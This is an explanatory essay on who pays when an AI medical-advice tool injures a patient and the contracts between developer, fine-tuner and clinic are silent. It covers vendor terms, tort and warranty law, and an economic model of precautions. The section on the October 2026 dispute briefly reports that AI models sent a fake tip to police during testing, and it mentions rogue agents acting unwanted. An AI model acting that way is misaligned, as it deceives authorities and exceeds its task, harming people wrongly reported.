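# Default liability rules for AI developers, fine-tuners and deployers when contracts are silent

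## The parties to an AI system and what a default liability rule decides

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When an AI system causes harm, any of several firms could be liable, because often one firm trains the model, another adapts it and a third puts it to use. The contracts between these firms can settle which of them bears the loss. If they do not, courts apply default rules, which hold unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

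The default rule determines who pays after an accident, and it can also change what firms do beforehand. A company that expects to pay has a reason to test its system and build in protections before release. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the prospect of having to pay as possibly one of the strongest incentives for preventing harm.

### From the developer to the patient

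The chain begins with the developer, the firm that trains the original or "base" model. A host, usually a cloud company, runs the model on its servers. A fine-tuner trains the model further for a narrower job, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. An integrator connects the model to other software, such as a patient-record system. The deployer uses the finished system in its own work or offers it to users. A user asks the system a question or gives it a task. The chain ends with the injured person, who may never have used the system.

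The names for these parties vary between sources. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model and "user" for the bank or clinic that uses the system. The EU AI Act calls the clinic the "deployer" and has its own test for who counts as a "provider".

One firm can fill several of these roles. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of system: those an organisation builds in-house, those that rely on another firm's model through a programming interface, and those a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. A hospital that builds its own tool has few other firms to share a loss with. Dividing a loss becomes difficult when the work is spread across several firms.

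In a hypothetical case, a developer licenses its base model to a fine-tuner with 20 staff. The fine-tuner trains the model to give medication advice and sells the result under its own name. A clinic buys the tool and acts on wrong advice from it, causing a patient an injury that costs her 1,000,000 euros or dollars, depending on where she lives. Neither the licence nor the sales contract has a term on who bears injury claims. For simplicity, assume that the fine-tuner does its own integration and the host has done nothing wrong.

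| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the base model, and the failures it found in testing | The training, the built-in safeguards, the licence terms |
| Host | Traffic on its servers, and who its customer is | Access to the servers |
| Fine-tuner | Its own data and tests, and the medical purpose | The weights, the choice of base model, the warnings it gives buyers |
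| Integrator | How the model connects to other software | What information reaches the model, and how its answers appear on screen |
| Deployer (the clinic) | Its patients, its staff and their routines | Which tasks the tool gets, and who checks its answers |
| User (a doctor or nurse) | One patient and one answer | Whether to follow the answer |
| Injured person | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

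No party in this table sees the whole system. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk that arose further up. A supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or it may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the interaction of parts that different firms supplied, and so appear only in use. Such interactions are difficult for liability law because the base model may pass the developer's tests and the fine-tuner's data may be accurate, yet the combination may still produce bad advice.

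The fine-tuner is in the most difficult position. The firm whose name is on the clinic's tool has 20 people and did not train the underlying model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a firm that modifies a model can raise its risks unintentionally, and may lack the access or information to find out. The developer is unlikely to be able to predict every modification. Brown adds that small businesses selling directly to customers may not have the power or capability to deal with every risk they pass on.

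Reed and colleagues argue that placing all responsibility on one party makes it answer for things outside its knowledge and control, though they would still hold the regulated user, here the clinic, primarily responsible. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models) are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for hosts and deployers whose choices contributed to the harm. Much of the difference between these positions arises because Reed and colleagues are writing about duties to a regulator, while Lior is talking about paying for harm.

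### Paying the patient, sharing the loss, answering to a regulator

People who ask who is liable may be asking who owes the injured person money, how the firms divide that loss among themselves, or which firm answers to a regulator for breaking a rule.

The patient cares about the first. She has to sue one or more of the firms because she cannot sue the tool. An AI system has no legal personality in English law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, and the same is true in the EU and the United States. If she sues the clinic and wins the full 1,000,000, the clinic may then demand that the fine-tuner and the developer contribute, which lawyers call recourse or contribution. That second dispute affects the patient only if the clinic runs out of money. In some places she can demand the whole sum from any one of the liable firms, which is called joint and several liability.

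Regulators act separately from liability claims. Brown describes a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer. In the UK, the medicines and devices agency assesses the tool's safety, the data-protection authority may call for documents about its models, and the care regulator looks at the hospital that uses it. These bodies can act before anyone is injured, and any fines they impose do not go to the patient.

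A contract between the firms can settle how they share the loss, but it rarely settles anything else, because not all liability comes from contracts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a non-binding statement on AI harms in English law. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the statement separates responsibilities that a party takes on voluntarily, mainly by contract, from liability that the law imposes, mainly through tort, the law of civil wrongs. The patient's claim rests on liability that the law imposes. She signed neither the licence nor the sales contract, and two companies cannot waive a third person's rights by agreeing between themselves.

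The parties can shift the cost between themselves afterwards. If the fine-tuner had given the clinic an indemnity, a promise to cover the clinic's liability to others, the clinic would pay the patient 1,000,000 and then collect the same amount from the fine-tuner. The patient's rights would not change. Similarly, the fine-tuner can promise to prepare the clinic's regulatory paperwork, but an agency will still pursue whichever firm the statute names.

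A licence that forbids medical use may still help the developer argue that it could not have foreseen what the clinic did. The clinic might also ask the patient to sign a waiver, although courts often refuse to enforce waivers of personal injury claims.

### What the patient has to prove

A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* reports the taskforce's statement that negligence is likely to be the main framework in English law where contracts do not allocate the loss. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that harm resulted. A clinic could fail to take reasonable care by selecting an unsuitable model or not validating its output, which are among the taskforce's examples for professionals listed in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

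Under strict liability, people must pay for the injuries their activity causes, however careful they were. Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of blasting dynamite near a neighbour and keeping a pet tiger. Weil would treat the development of frontier AI in much the same way.

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. In the EU a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, while many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. It is uncertain whether a model is a product at all. American developers argue that state product liability laws do not cover their models, and courts are unsure, according to Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a campaign document for a bill that would reject the developers'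 position.

Under each of these theories, the patient must also prove causation. She must show that she would not have been injured without the defendant's conduct or the defect, and that the connection to her injury is close enough to justify liability. Someone else's act can break that connection. The Institute for Law & AI warns that courts may treat a malicious actor's alteration of a model as an intervening cause that relieves the developer of liability. Nobody acted maliciously in the clinic case, so the developer would have to argue instead that ordinary fine-tuning by a paying customer changed the model so much that the developer is no longer responsible for it.

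The choice between negligence and strict liability can decide whether the patient recovers anything from the fine-tuner. If the fine-tuner tested its tool as thoroughly as any reasonable firm would have and the error still got through, it owes her nothing in negligence but 1,000,000 under strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Patients would then have to prove carelessness while norms of good practice are still forming, though Lior thinks the opacity of AI is a smaller obstacle than it seems. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact without examining the software.

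### Defaults, mandatory rules and presumptions

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, contains a typical default rule. A merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, unless the seller excludes that promise in sufficiently clear words. Courts differ on whether software counts as goods. If the tool does, the fine-tuner has made this promise to the clinic even though nobody wrote it down.

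A mandatory rule applies whatever the parties agree. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a firm cannot limit or exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

A rebuttable presumption is a fact that a court takes as true until the other side disproves it. The same directive applies one to firms that withhold evidence. If a fine-tuner fails to disclose relevant test records after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. This presumption does not change the law, but it may decide the case for a patient who cannot inspect the model to prove a defect.

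A default can also depend on what each side knew. Reed and colleagues cite the United Nations' model law on automated contracting, which makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. That law covers transactions, not injuries, but lawmakers could write a similar rule for injuries. They could also use a penalty default, which is deliberately set against the better-informed firm so that it has to disclose what it knows in order to contract out.

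A default can apply when a contract is silent, incomplete or unenforceable. In the clinic case the contracts have no term on injury claims, so the default allocates the entire 1,000,000 among the firms. If the developer had promised to cover copyright claims, or harm from the "unmodified" model, a court would have to interpret those words before it knew how much was left for the default. A court might also refuse to enforce a term that covers the accident exactly. The firms set their prices in reliance on that term, so the loss then falls on a firm that had paid, or thought it had paid, to avoid it. A Senate draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a subtitle on "unconscionable liability limitations", which suggests that her office expects such terms to be common enough to need a rule.

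### The dispute of October 2026

These distinctions became a political issue in the United States in autumn 2026. The Trump administration has declined to write new AI safeguards and relies on existing liability law, an approach that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, also prefers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that nothing would secure safety better than making "the creators" of AI systems pay for the harm their products do. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

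In the clinic case, "creators" fits the developer, which trained the model, and it fits the fine-tuner about as well, since the fine-tuner changed the model and sold it under its own name. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for the damage when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, does something nobody wanted. Both the developer and whoever deploys the agent shape its behaviour. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do.

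The administration's earlier proposals complicate Bessent's position. The White House's March recommendations to Congress, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would let states continue to enforce general laws against developers and users, but would stop them from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". If the clinic used the tool unlawfully, the developer could invoke that principle against a state penalty. The wording leaves it unclear whether damages awarded to the patient would count as a penalty.

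For some harms there may be nobody to sue. Weil told Bloomberg, as Stanciuc reports, that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. His warning applies most directly to agents that break into computer systems, because the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The injured patient is in a better position because a negligence claim does not require intent.

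Two proposals in Congress would put more of the burden on developers, under different standards. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is close to negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, which is strict liability. One argument for moving the loss away from users such as the clinic is that they may have little technical expertise. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses in that position should bear all these risks.

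By mid-November the task force had softened its tone. Ketan (2026), in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, reports that it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for twelve months so that companies would report security incidents voluntarily. Despite the headline, such advice concerns only the action agencies take against a company, and would not reduce a patient's claim for 1,000,000.

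## What model contracts say about liability and where they are silent

The licence in the clinic case has no term on injury claims. The largest developers do address liability in their standard terms, which a business customer can accept with a click. Under those terms, a fine-tuner whose model gives wrong medical advice can recover little from the developer and may have to reimburse the developer for third-party claims. Default rules still matter because the terms do not cover some losses and do not bind parties that never accepted them, such as the clinic and the patient.

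### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern firms that build products on its models for their own customers. Anthropic supplies the service and its outputs "as is", with no warranty of quality or accuracy. If it is liable to one of these firms anyway, it owes at most the fees that firm paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for indirect losses such as lost profits.

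The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement had a similar structure but added a promise that the services would work materially as their documentation describes. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a newer version took effect in January 2026. According to the site's machine-written summary, customers can still recover no more than they paid in the past twelve months. SaaSGuard (2026), a site that grades software contracts, also reports a 12-month formula for the cap in Google Cloud's main agreement. For previews and other unfinished products, Google Cloud limits liability to the ordinary cap or $25,000, whichever is less.

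All three developers indemnify customers against intellectual property claims. If a publisher sues a customer because a model's output copied the publisher's text, the developer will usually defend the case and pay. The developers make no such promise for claims over a patient's injury.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None on quality or accuracy; "as is" | Services match their documentation; otherwise "as is" | Warns that output may be inaccurate; previews "as is" |
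| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees for 12 months; at most $25,000 for previews |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Previews keep any exception for negligent death or injury in the main agreement |
| Developer indemnifies | Intellectual property claims over paid use, training data and outputs | Intellectual property claims over the services and, for API and enterprise customers, outputs | Intellectual property claims over training data and over unmodified outputs of listed paid services |
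| Customer indemnifies | Claims related to its inputs or data, or to prohibited uses | Claims related to its applications, its content or use in breach of the agreement | Claims over its data or applications |
| Effect of fine-tuning or modification | No cover so far as the claim arises from the customer's modification | No cover for modified services; cover for outputs probably survives lawful fine-tuning | Cover continues for outputs of fine-tuned Google models, but not for the customer's own models |

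OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older agreement, excluded from its indemnity any claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. The 2025 agreement mentions only modification. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the indemnity for outputs if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files, which implies that fine-tuning does not always end the indemnity. Google explicitly covers the outputs of a Google model that a customer has fine-tuned through Google's service, provided the customer had the rights to the training data. It gives no indemnity for models with separate licences, which include many open-weight models.

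Google also keeps the intellectual property in the fine-tuned model, but makes the customer solely responsible for changing or switching off its safety filters. A medical fine-tuner could have good reason to loosen a filter, such as one that blocks questions about lethal doses, but it would be responsible for that choice.

### An uncapped promise in one direction

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI applies its liability cap to indemnities, so both sides face unlimited liability under them. In an injury case, though, only the customer's indemnity is relevant. OpenAI's customers must indemnify it against third-party claims related to their applications, whatever the type of harm, and the clinic's tool would be such an application.

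Suppose the fine-tuner had accepted terms like OpenAI's and paid 60,000 in fees over the past year. If the fine-tuner compensates the patient and then claims against the developer, it can recover at most 60,000 of the 1,000,000 it paid, unless the developer was grossly negligent. It may recover nothing if the tribunal treats the payment to the patient as an indirect loss. If the patient sues the developer and wins, the developer can demand the full 1,000,000 from the fine-tuner. As long as the fine-tuner can pay, the developer loses no more than 60,000 whichever firm the patient sues.

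The indemnity may be narrower than it looks. American courts often require clear wording before they make one firm pay for another's negligence, and a promise about "Customer Applications" does not mention the developer's own negligence.

Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to its customers' inputs or data, or to uses that its policies prohibit. A nurse's question to the tool is an input, so Anthropic could argue that a lawsuit over the answer is "related to" it. The fine-tuner would reply that the patient's complaint is about the output, which the terms define separately. The indemnity also does not apply to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of law, but this exception does not list ordinary negligence.

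A restriction on medical use could decide the dispute sooner. Google Cloud bars customers from using its generative AI for clinical purposes, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the service in clinical practice or to give medical advice. A fine-tuner that built the clinic's tool on Gemini under either set of terms would have been in breach from its first sale.

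OpenAI's softer wording describes its services as not intended for diagnosis or treatment and leaves compliance with health law to the customer. But OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, and in that product's terms it tells clinicians to verify the information and not to rely mainly on the output when deciding about a patient. A developer that sells such a product would struggle to argue that it never foresaw medical use, though it could still argue that it never promised the model was fit for unsupervised use.

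### Losses that the terms assign badly or not at all

The largest gap is bodily injury to someone outside the contract. OpenAI's terms cover it only through the customer's general promise about applications. If an Anthropic customer follows every rule and the model's answer still injures someone, no indemnity clearly applies. Ordinary law then determines who owes what, although the liability cap still limits what the customer can recover from Anthropic.

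It is easier to tell who bears the loss when wrong output injures nobody. The clinic might spend 40,000 rechecking every prescription after finding one error. Between the developer and its customer, the fine-tuner, the customer bears that cost. OpenAI's terms make the customer solely responsible for evaluating accuracy, and Anthropic's require it to decide where human review is appropriate. Anthropic's terms also require the customer to warn its users to check factual statements independently. If the fine-tuner didn't pass that warning on, it broke its contract with the developer, and the clinic has a good argument that the fine-tuner was careless. But these terms do not divide the 40,000 between the fine-tuner and the clinic, because the clinic has no contract with the developer.

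Suppose the tool discriminates by giving worse advice to patients whose records contain translated notes. The flaw could have come from the base model's training data, the fine-tuner's data or the two together. Anthropic's terms require the developer to comply with the laws that apply to providing the service, and the customer with those that apply to using it, but they include no method for determining the source of the flaw.

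A firm fined by a regulator usually bears the fine itself. Anthropic's indemnities cover court judgments for third parties and approved settlements, which probably don't include an agency's fine. If a regulator fined the clinic because of a defect in the base model, the clinic would have no contract with the developer that it could use to recover the money, and its contract with the fine-tuner, which is silent on liability, would not help much either.

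An update to the model can cause harm even if everyone did their job properly at the start. The 2025 OpenAI agreement allows the company to update its services. If an update materially reduces functionality, OpenAI notifies the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement on thirty days' notice. The clause does not provide for compensation.

The fine-tuner could therefore test the tool in March and sell it in April, and an update in June could then make it worse at spotting drug interactions. It is doubtful whether a small loss of accuracy on one medical task counts as reduced "functionality". Even if it does, a firm with 20 staff may not discover the problem within five days. The promise about documentation would help only if the documents described the ability that declined.

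The terms are much clearer about agents. OpenAI makes users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf, and Google makes the customer solely responsible for the tasks an agentic service performs. If the clinic's tool could send prescriptions to a pharmacy by itself, the fine-tuner would find it hard to shift liability to the model's developer. These terms are nearly the opposite of Treasury Secretary Bessent's position that the creators of AI should pay. A law that made developers liable to victims would not by itself change who ultimately pays, because a developer could compensate the victim and then collect from its customer. Some bills before Congress therefore also address liability waivers.

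### How the law fills a silent contract

Both contracts in the clinic case are silent, and the terms the law supplies instead depend on the country and on what the seller sold.

In the United States, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code supplies two relevant warranties for goods. The first, merchantability, promises that the goods are fit for ordinary use. The second applies when the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose something suitable. The second seems to fit this case well, since the fine-tuner advertised a tool for medication advice and the clinic had no way to judge the model itself.

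Neither warranty requires proof of carelessness. If the tool was unfit and this caused the injury, the clinic can claim what it had to pay the patient as a loss resulting from the breach, even if the fine-tuner tested thoroughly. In some states the warranty also covers people outside the contract whom the goods could be expected to affect, so the patient might be able to claim under it herself.

All of this assumes that the tool is "goods", which the Code defines broadly as movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software qualified because a program on a disk is as tangible and movable as a music recording. That reasoning is harder to apply to hosted software. If clinic staff log in through a browser, the fine-tuner delivers nothing movable, and a court may decide that it sold a service. If a deal includes both goods and services, American courts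 usually ask which was its main purpose.

For a service, the usual default is only a duty to perform with reasonable care. A fine-tuner that took reasonable care would owe the clinic nothing under the contract, whereas a seller of goods would owe 1,000,000. Under present law, that difference might depend on whether the clinic downloaded the tool or logged in to it, which would be odd.

Irish law, which Anthropic's terms choose for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, also distinguishes between goods and services. Under Ireland's Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980, a business that supplies a service implicitly promises that it has the necessary skill and will use due skill, care and diligence. A seller of goods implicitly promises merchantable quality and fitness for any purpose the buyer made known. As in America, a careful fine-tuner would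 be safer if the law treated it as a supplier of services.

### What an "as is" clause removes

If the fine-tuner had copied "as is" into its contract with an American clinic, it would normally have removed both of the Code's implied warranties. A seller can also exclude the warranty of merchantability by name, but in a written contract the exclusion must be conspicuous, which is why developers print their disclaimers in capital letters.

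In Ireland, a business that supplies services to another business can exclude the implied promise of skill and care with an express term. If it sells goods instead, its exclusion of the implied promises of quality and fitness is enforceable only if it is fair and reasonable. The clinic could argue that an exclusion fails this test because it had less bargaining power or little chance to understand the risk. An Irish court that classified a hosted model as a service would not apply the test.

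An "as is" clause does not remove promises the seller actually made. If the fine-tuner's brochure said that the tool checks every dose against current guidelines, the clinic can probably still hold the fine-tuner to that. The clause also does not affect the patient's own claims.

Equitable indemnity, a court-made form of recourse that needs no contract between the firms, also remains available. California, whose law governs Anthropic's terms for customers outside Europe, divides the loss in proportion to fault, an approach its Supreme Court adopted in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978). A firm can recover only from a party that is itself legally responsible for the injury.

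Say a court finds the clinic 30 percent at fault, the fine-tuner 50 percent and the developer 20 percent, and the clinic has already paid the patient the full 1,000,000. If the contracts are silent, the clinic recovers 500,000 from the fine-tuner and 200,000 from the developer. If the fine-tuner has accepted an OpenAI-style indemnity, and the court reads it broadly, the developer still pays the clinic 200,000 but then recovers that amount from the fine-tuner, who pays 700,000 in total. The clinic recovers the same amount either way because it never agreed to the developer's terms.

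| Who finally bears the loss | Both contracts silent | Fine-tuner has indemnified the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Fine-tuner | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Developer | 200,000 | 0 |

If the fine-tuner instead paid the patient and then sought the developer's 200,000 share, Anthropic's terms would limit the fine-tuner's recovery to a year's fees, because the cap covers negligence and product liability as well as breach of contract.

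Courts commonly read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. Anthropic's terms also displace this rule, because customers agree that neither side counts as the drafter. A fine-tuner could therefore lose the benefit of the rule in a dispute over what "related to" means.

The fine-tuner's dispute with the base model's developer would probably be heard in private. Anthropic sends disputes to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for the rest, and OpenAI also requires arbitration. The patient and the clinic have not agreed to arbitrate, so they can go to court. The fine-tuner could therefore lose both cases if a judge finds the base model defective and an arbitrator finds that it worked properly. This area of law also lacks precedents, and private awards do little to create them.

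### Should firms be free to shift the loss?

Taorui Guan, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, has studied how AI providers allocate copyright risk by contract. In some of the contracts he describes, users carry most of the risk and must indemnify the provider. In others, the user and provider share the risk, with the user promising diligence and the provider offering safeguards and partial indemnities. He also describes a model in which the provider acts as a gatekeeper, manages its training data and gives a comprehensive indemnity.

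Guan warns that broad user indemnities can weaken deterrence. The provider controls the training data and many of the safeguards, so it can often prevent infringement more easily than a user can. If the user has promised to pay, the provider has less reason to prevent it, and the burden falls on someone with little ability to oversee the system. Guan wants governments to intervene against such terms and proposes evidence-based caps and duties that match each party's ability to reduce the risk.

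His subject is copyright, but his argument also applies to injuries, perhaps with more force. For copyright claims, the three developers' terms resemble his shared model. For a patient's injury, OpenAI's terms look much more like his model in which users carry the risk. OpenAI has promised to pay for copyright claims, which its corporate customers fear, but has left those customers to deal with injuries to outsiders.

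The main reply is that commercial parties price risk better than courts do. A fine-tuner knows what its product is for, how many clinics will use it and what it can afford to insure. A judge learns these things from lawyers years later, after the accident has made the danger look obvious. If the developer can prevent an error cheaply, the two firms should be able to agree that it will and adjust the price, and a fine-tuner that accepts more risk can ask for a discount.

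Negotiated contracts give this reply some support. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that broad disclaimers remain common for standardized AI products but are under pressure where vendors use AI to perform contracted services. Sophisticated customers ask for testing obligations, accuracy standards and points at which a person must review the work, while vendors ask for exceptions covering bad inputs, modifications and misuse. The firm favours making the vendor responsible for the product it delivers and the customer for how it uses it, with a general cap on liability for ordinary defects and separate or higher caps for particular risks.

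Under a contract like that, the fine-tuner in the clinic case would be liable for a wrong dosage rule that was already in the tool at delivery. The clinic would be liable if its staff entered the wrong weight for the patient or skipped a doctor's check that the contract required. Both firms would know before the accident which precautions they were responsible for, and could buy insurance accordingly.

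The reply is much less convincing for standard terms. A firm with 20 staff that clicks "I agree" has not bargained over bodily injury, and it cannot easily demand a discount for a risk in a model it cannot inspect. Courts price risk imperfectly, but in that situation nobody else has priced it. The patient is in a worse position still, because she has no say in the bargain, and the two firms can both benefit from leaving her with a claim against the one that has no money.

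## How the choice of default affects what each firm spends on safety

Guan objected that broad user indemnities weaken deterrence. Economists can work out how far that is true with a simple model, in which they add the cost of accidents to the cost of precautions and look for the combination with the lowest total.

### Care, risk and the lowest total cost

Call the developer's yearly spending on care D, the fine-tuner's F and the clinic's C. If p is the yearly probability of an accident given that spending, and L is the loss from an accident, the total expected cost is D + F + C + (p × L). More care raises the sum of the first three terms and lowers the last. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it removes. Judge Learned Hand used the same comparison as his test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947).

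In the clinic case, L is 1,000,000. Suppose the chance of an accident in a given year is 3 percent without any precautions, so the expected annual loss is 30,000. Suppose also that each firm can take one precaution and that the effects of the precautions add up. The figures are invented.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests the base model on medical questions | 4,000 | 1 point | 10,000 |
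| Fine-tuner evaluates the finished tool | 5,000 | 1 point | 10,000 |
| Clinic has a pharmacist review the advice | 6,000 | Half a point | 5,000 |

The three firms can keep their total cost to 19,000 at best, by spending 9,000 on the first two precautions and accepting a remaining risk of 1 percent, which represents an expected loss of 10,000. Adding the pharmacist's review would raise the total to 20,000. The patient would presumably still prefer the review, and she may be right. If the true loss from her injury is more than 1,200,000, perhaps because courts undervalue pain, the review saves more than it costs.

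### Who takes care when the firms do not bargain

We first consider strict liability, assuming that the patient always recovers her whole loss and that the firms never negotiate with each other. If the clinic alone is liable, the developer and the fine-tuner bear none of the loss, so they take no precautions. The clinic takes none either, because its review would cost 6,000 and save 5,000. The total is 30,000, the same as if nobody were liable.

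If only the developer is liable, it spends 4,000 on testing because that saves it 10,000. The other firms spend nothing on safety, and the total cost is 24,000. If only the fine-tuner is liable, it evaluates its tool, the developer skips its tests, and the total cost is 25,000.

Although it sounds fairer, splitting the loss into equal thirds brings the total back to 30,000 because no firm saves enough to justify spending on safety. The developer's testing would cost 4,000 and reduce the expected loss by 10,000, but the developer would save only its own third of that reduction, 3,333. The fine-tuner would spend 5,000 to save 3,333, and the clinic would spend 6,000 to save 1,667.

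This result depends heavily on each firm's share of the loss. The developer will test when it bears at least 40 percent of the loss, and the fine-tuner will evaluate when it bears at least 50 percent. Assigning 45 percent to the developer, 55 percent to the fine-tuner and nothing to the clinic would therefore reach 19,000, but a legislature would have to know the firms' costs to choose those shares.

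Splitting the loss is a much bigger problem for a specialised tool with one or two buyers than for one that hundreds of clinics use, because a developer that tests its model once protects every clinic that uses the tool. With two identical clinics, an equal three-way split is already enough to give both the developer and the fine-tuner a financial reason to spend on safety, because the developer saves 6,667 by spending 4,000 and the fine-tuner saves the same amount by spending 5,000.

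Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it left out a precaution that was worth its cost. If courts apply that standard correctly, the developer has to test and the fine-tuner has to evaluate, while the clinic can skip the review. Both firms comply because that is cheaper than being liable for the accident, and the total is 19,000. But the patient bears the remaining 10,000 of expected loss.

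Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) why this works when several people can prevent an accident. Drivers take due care to avoid liability. Pedestrians then know that they will bear the cost of any accident that still happens, so they take care as well. The same reasoning applies to the three firms. Each expects the others to meet their standards, so a firm that falls short can't count on them to share the cost of an accident. Its incentive to take care is therefore not reduced, and meeting its own standard is its cheapest option.

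Negligence, though, requires the court to judge which precautions each firm should take. If the court did not realise that a developer could usefully test a base model for medical errors, the developer would skip the tests and the total would rise to 25,000. If the court wrongly required the clinic to use the pharmacist's review, the total would rise to 20,000. In this example, requiring too little of the developer is worse than requiring too much of the clinic.

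Shavell also pointed out that negligence does not limit how much of a risky activity people engage in. A careful developer bears none of the remaining 10,000 per clinic, so it will sell to clinics where the tool is worth less than the harm it does. Under strict liability the price would include that 10,000, and those clinics would not buy.

### What bargaining can repair

The example so far assumes that the firms do not bargain. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining were free, the parties would take the same precautions whoever was liable. If the clinic is liable, it can offer the developer 5,000 to run the tests and the fine-tuner 6,000 to run the evaluation. Each of those firms makes a profit of 1,000, and the clinic spends 11,000 to remove 20,000 of expected loss. The total is 19,000 again. The default still affects which firms end up richer, but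 it no longer affects safety.

Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free, and its cost makes the choice of default matter again. If a negotiation among all three firms costs 8,000 and the clinic is liable, a deal would save 11,000, so the firms negotiate and the total, including the negotiation, is 27,000. If the developer is liable, it already tests, and a deal would save only 5,000, the net benefit of the fine-tuner's evaluation. The firms therefore do not negotiate, and the total stays at 24,000. If a negotiation costs 12,000, it is not worthwhile under either rule.

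| Who is liable | No bargaining | Free bargaining | Negotiation costs 8,000 | Negotiation costs 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 30,000 | 19,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Fine-tuner | 25,000 | 19,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Developer | 24,000 | 19,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| All three, in equal thirds | 30,000 | 19,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Only a careless firm (negligence) | 19,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 |

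The 27,000 for the clinic is a low estimate. The clinic has no contract with the developer, so it would probably have to negotiate with each firm separately. Each negotiation would cost 8,000, which is more than the net gain from either the developer's tests (6,000) or the fine-tuner's evaluation (5,000). Neither negotiation would then be worthwhile, and the total would be 30,000.

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that because people often fail to reach the right deal, the law should place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Here that is the developer, which can remove a point of risk for 4,000. The fine-tuner would have to spend 5,000 to do the same, and the clinic would have to spend 6,000 to remove half a point.

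A court will rarely know each firm's costs this precisely. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier question: which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer? For a medical tool, that could well be the fine-tuner, which chose the model and knows its purpose. The developer may not even know that a licensee is selling its model to clinics.

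Calabresi also suggested that, in cases of doubt, the loss should fall on the party that could most cheaply pay others to fix a mistaken allocation. In this case, only the fine-tuner has contracts with both the developer and the clinic. If it turned out that the clinic could review prescriptions for 2,000, the review would be worth having, and the fine-tuner could write it into the sales contract. The developer would have to go through the fine-tuner to get the same result.

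### Penalty defaults and the firm that holds the records

Bargaining can also fail because one firm knows something the other does not. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that some gaps are deliberate, because a party may stay silent when raising a subject would reveal something that costs it money. Courts were usually advised to fill a gap with the term that most parties would have wanted. For deliberate gaps, Ayres and Gertner instead proposed a penalty default, which the better-informed party can escape only by speaking up.

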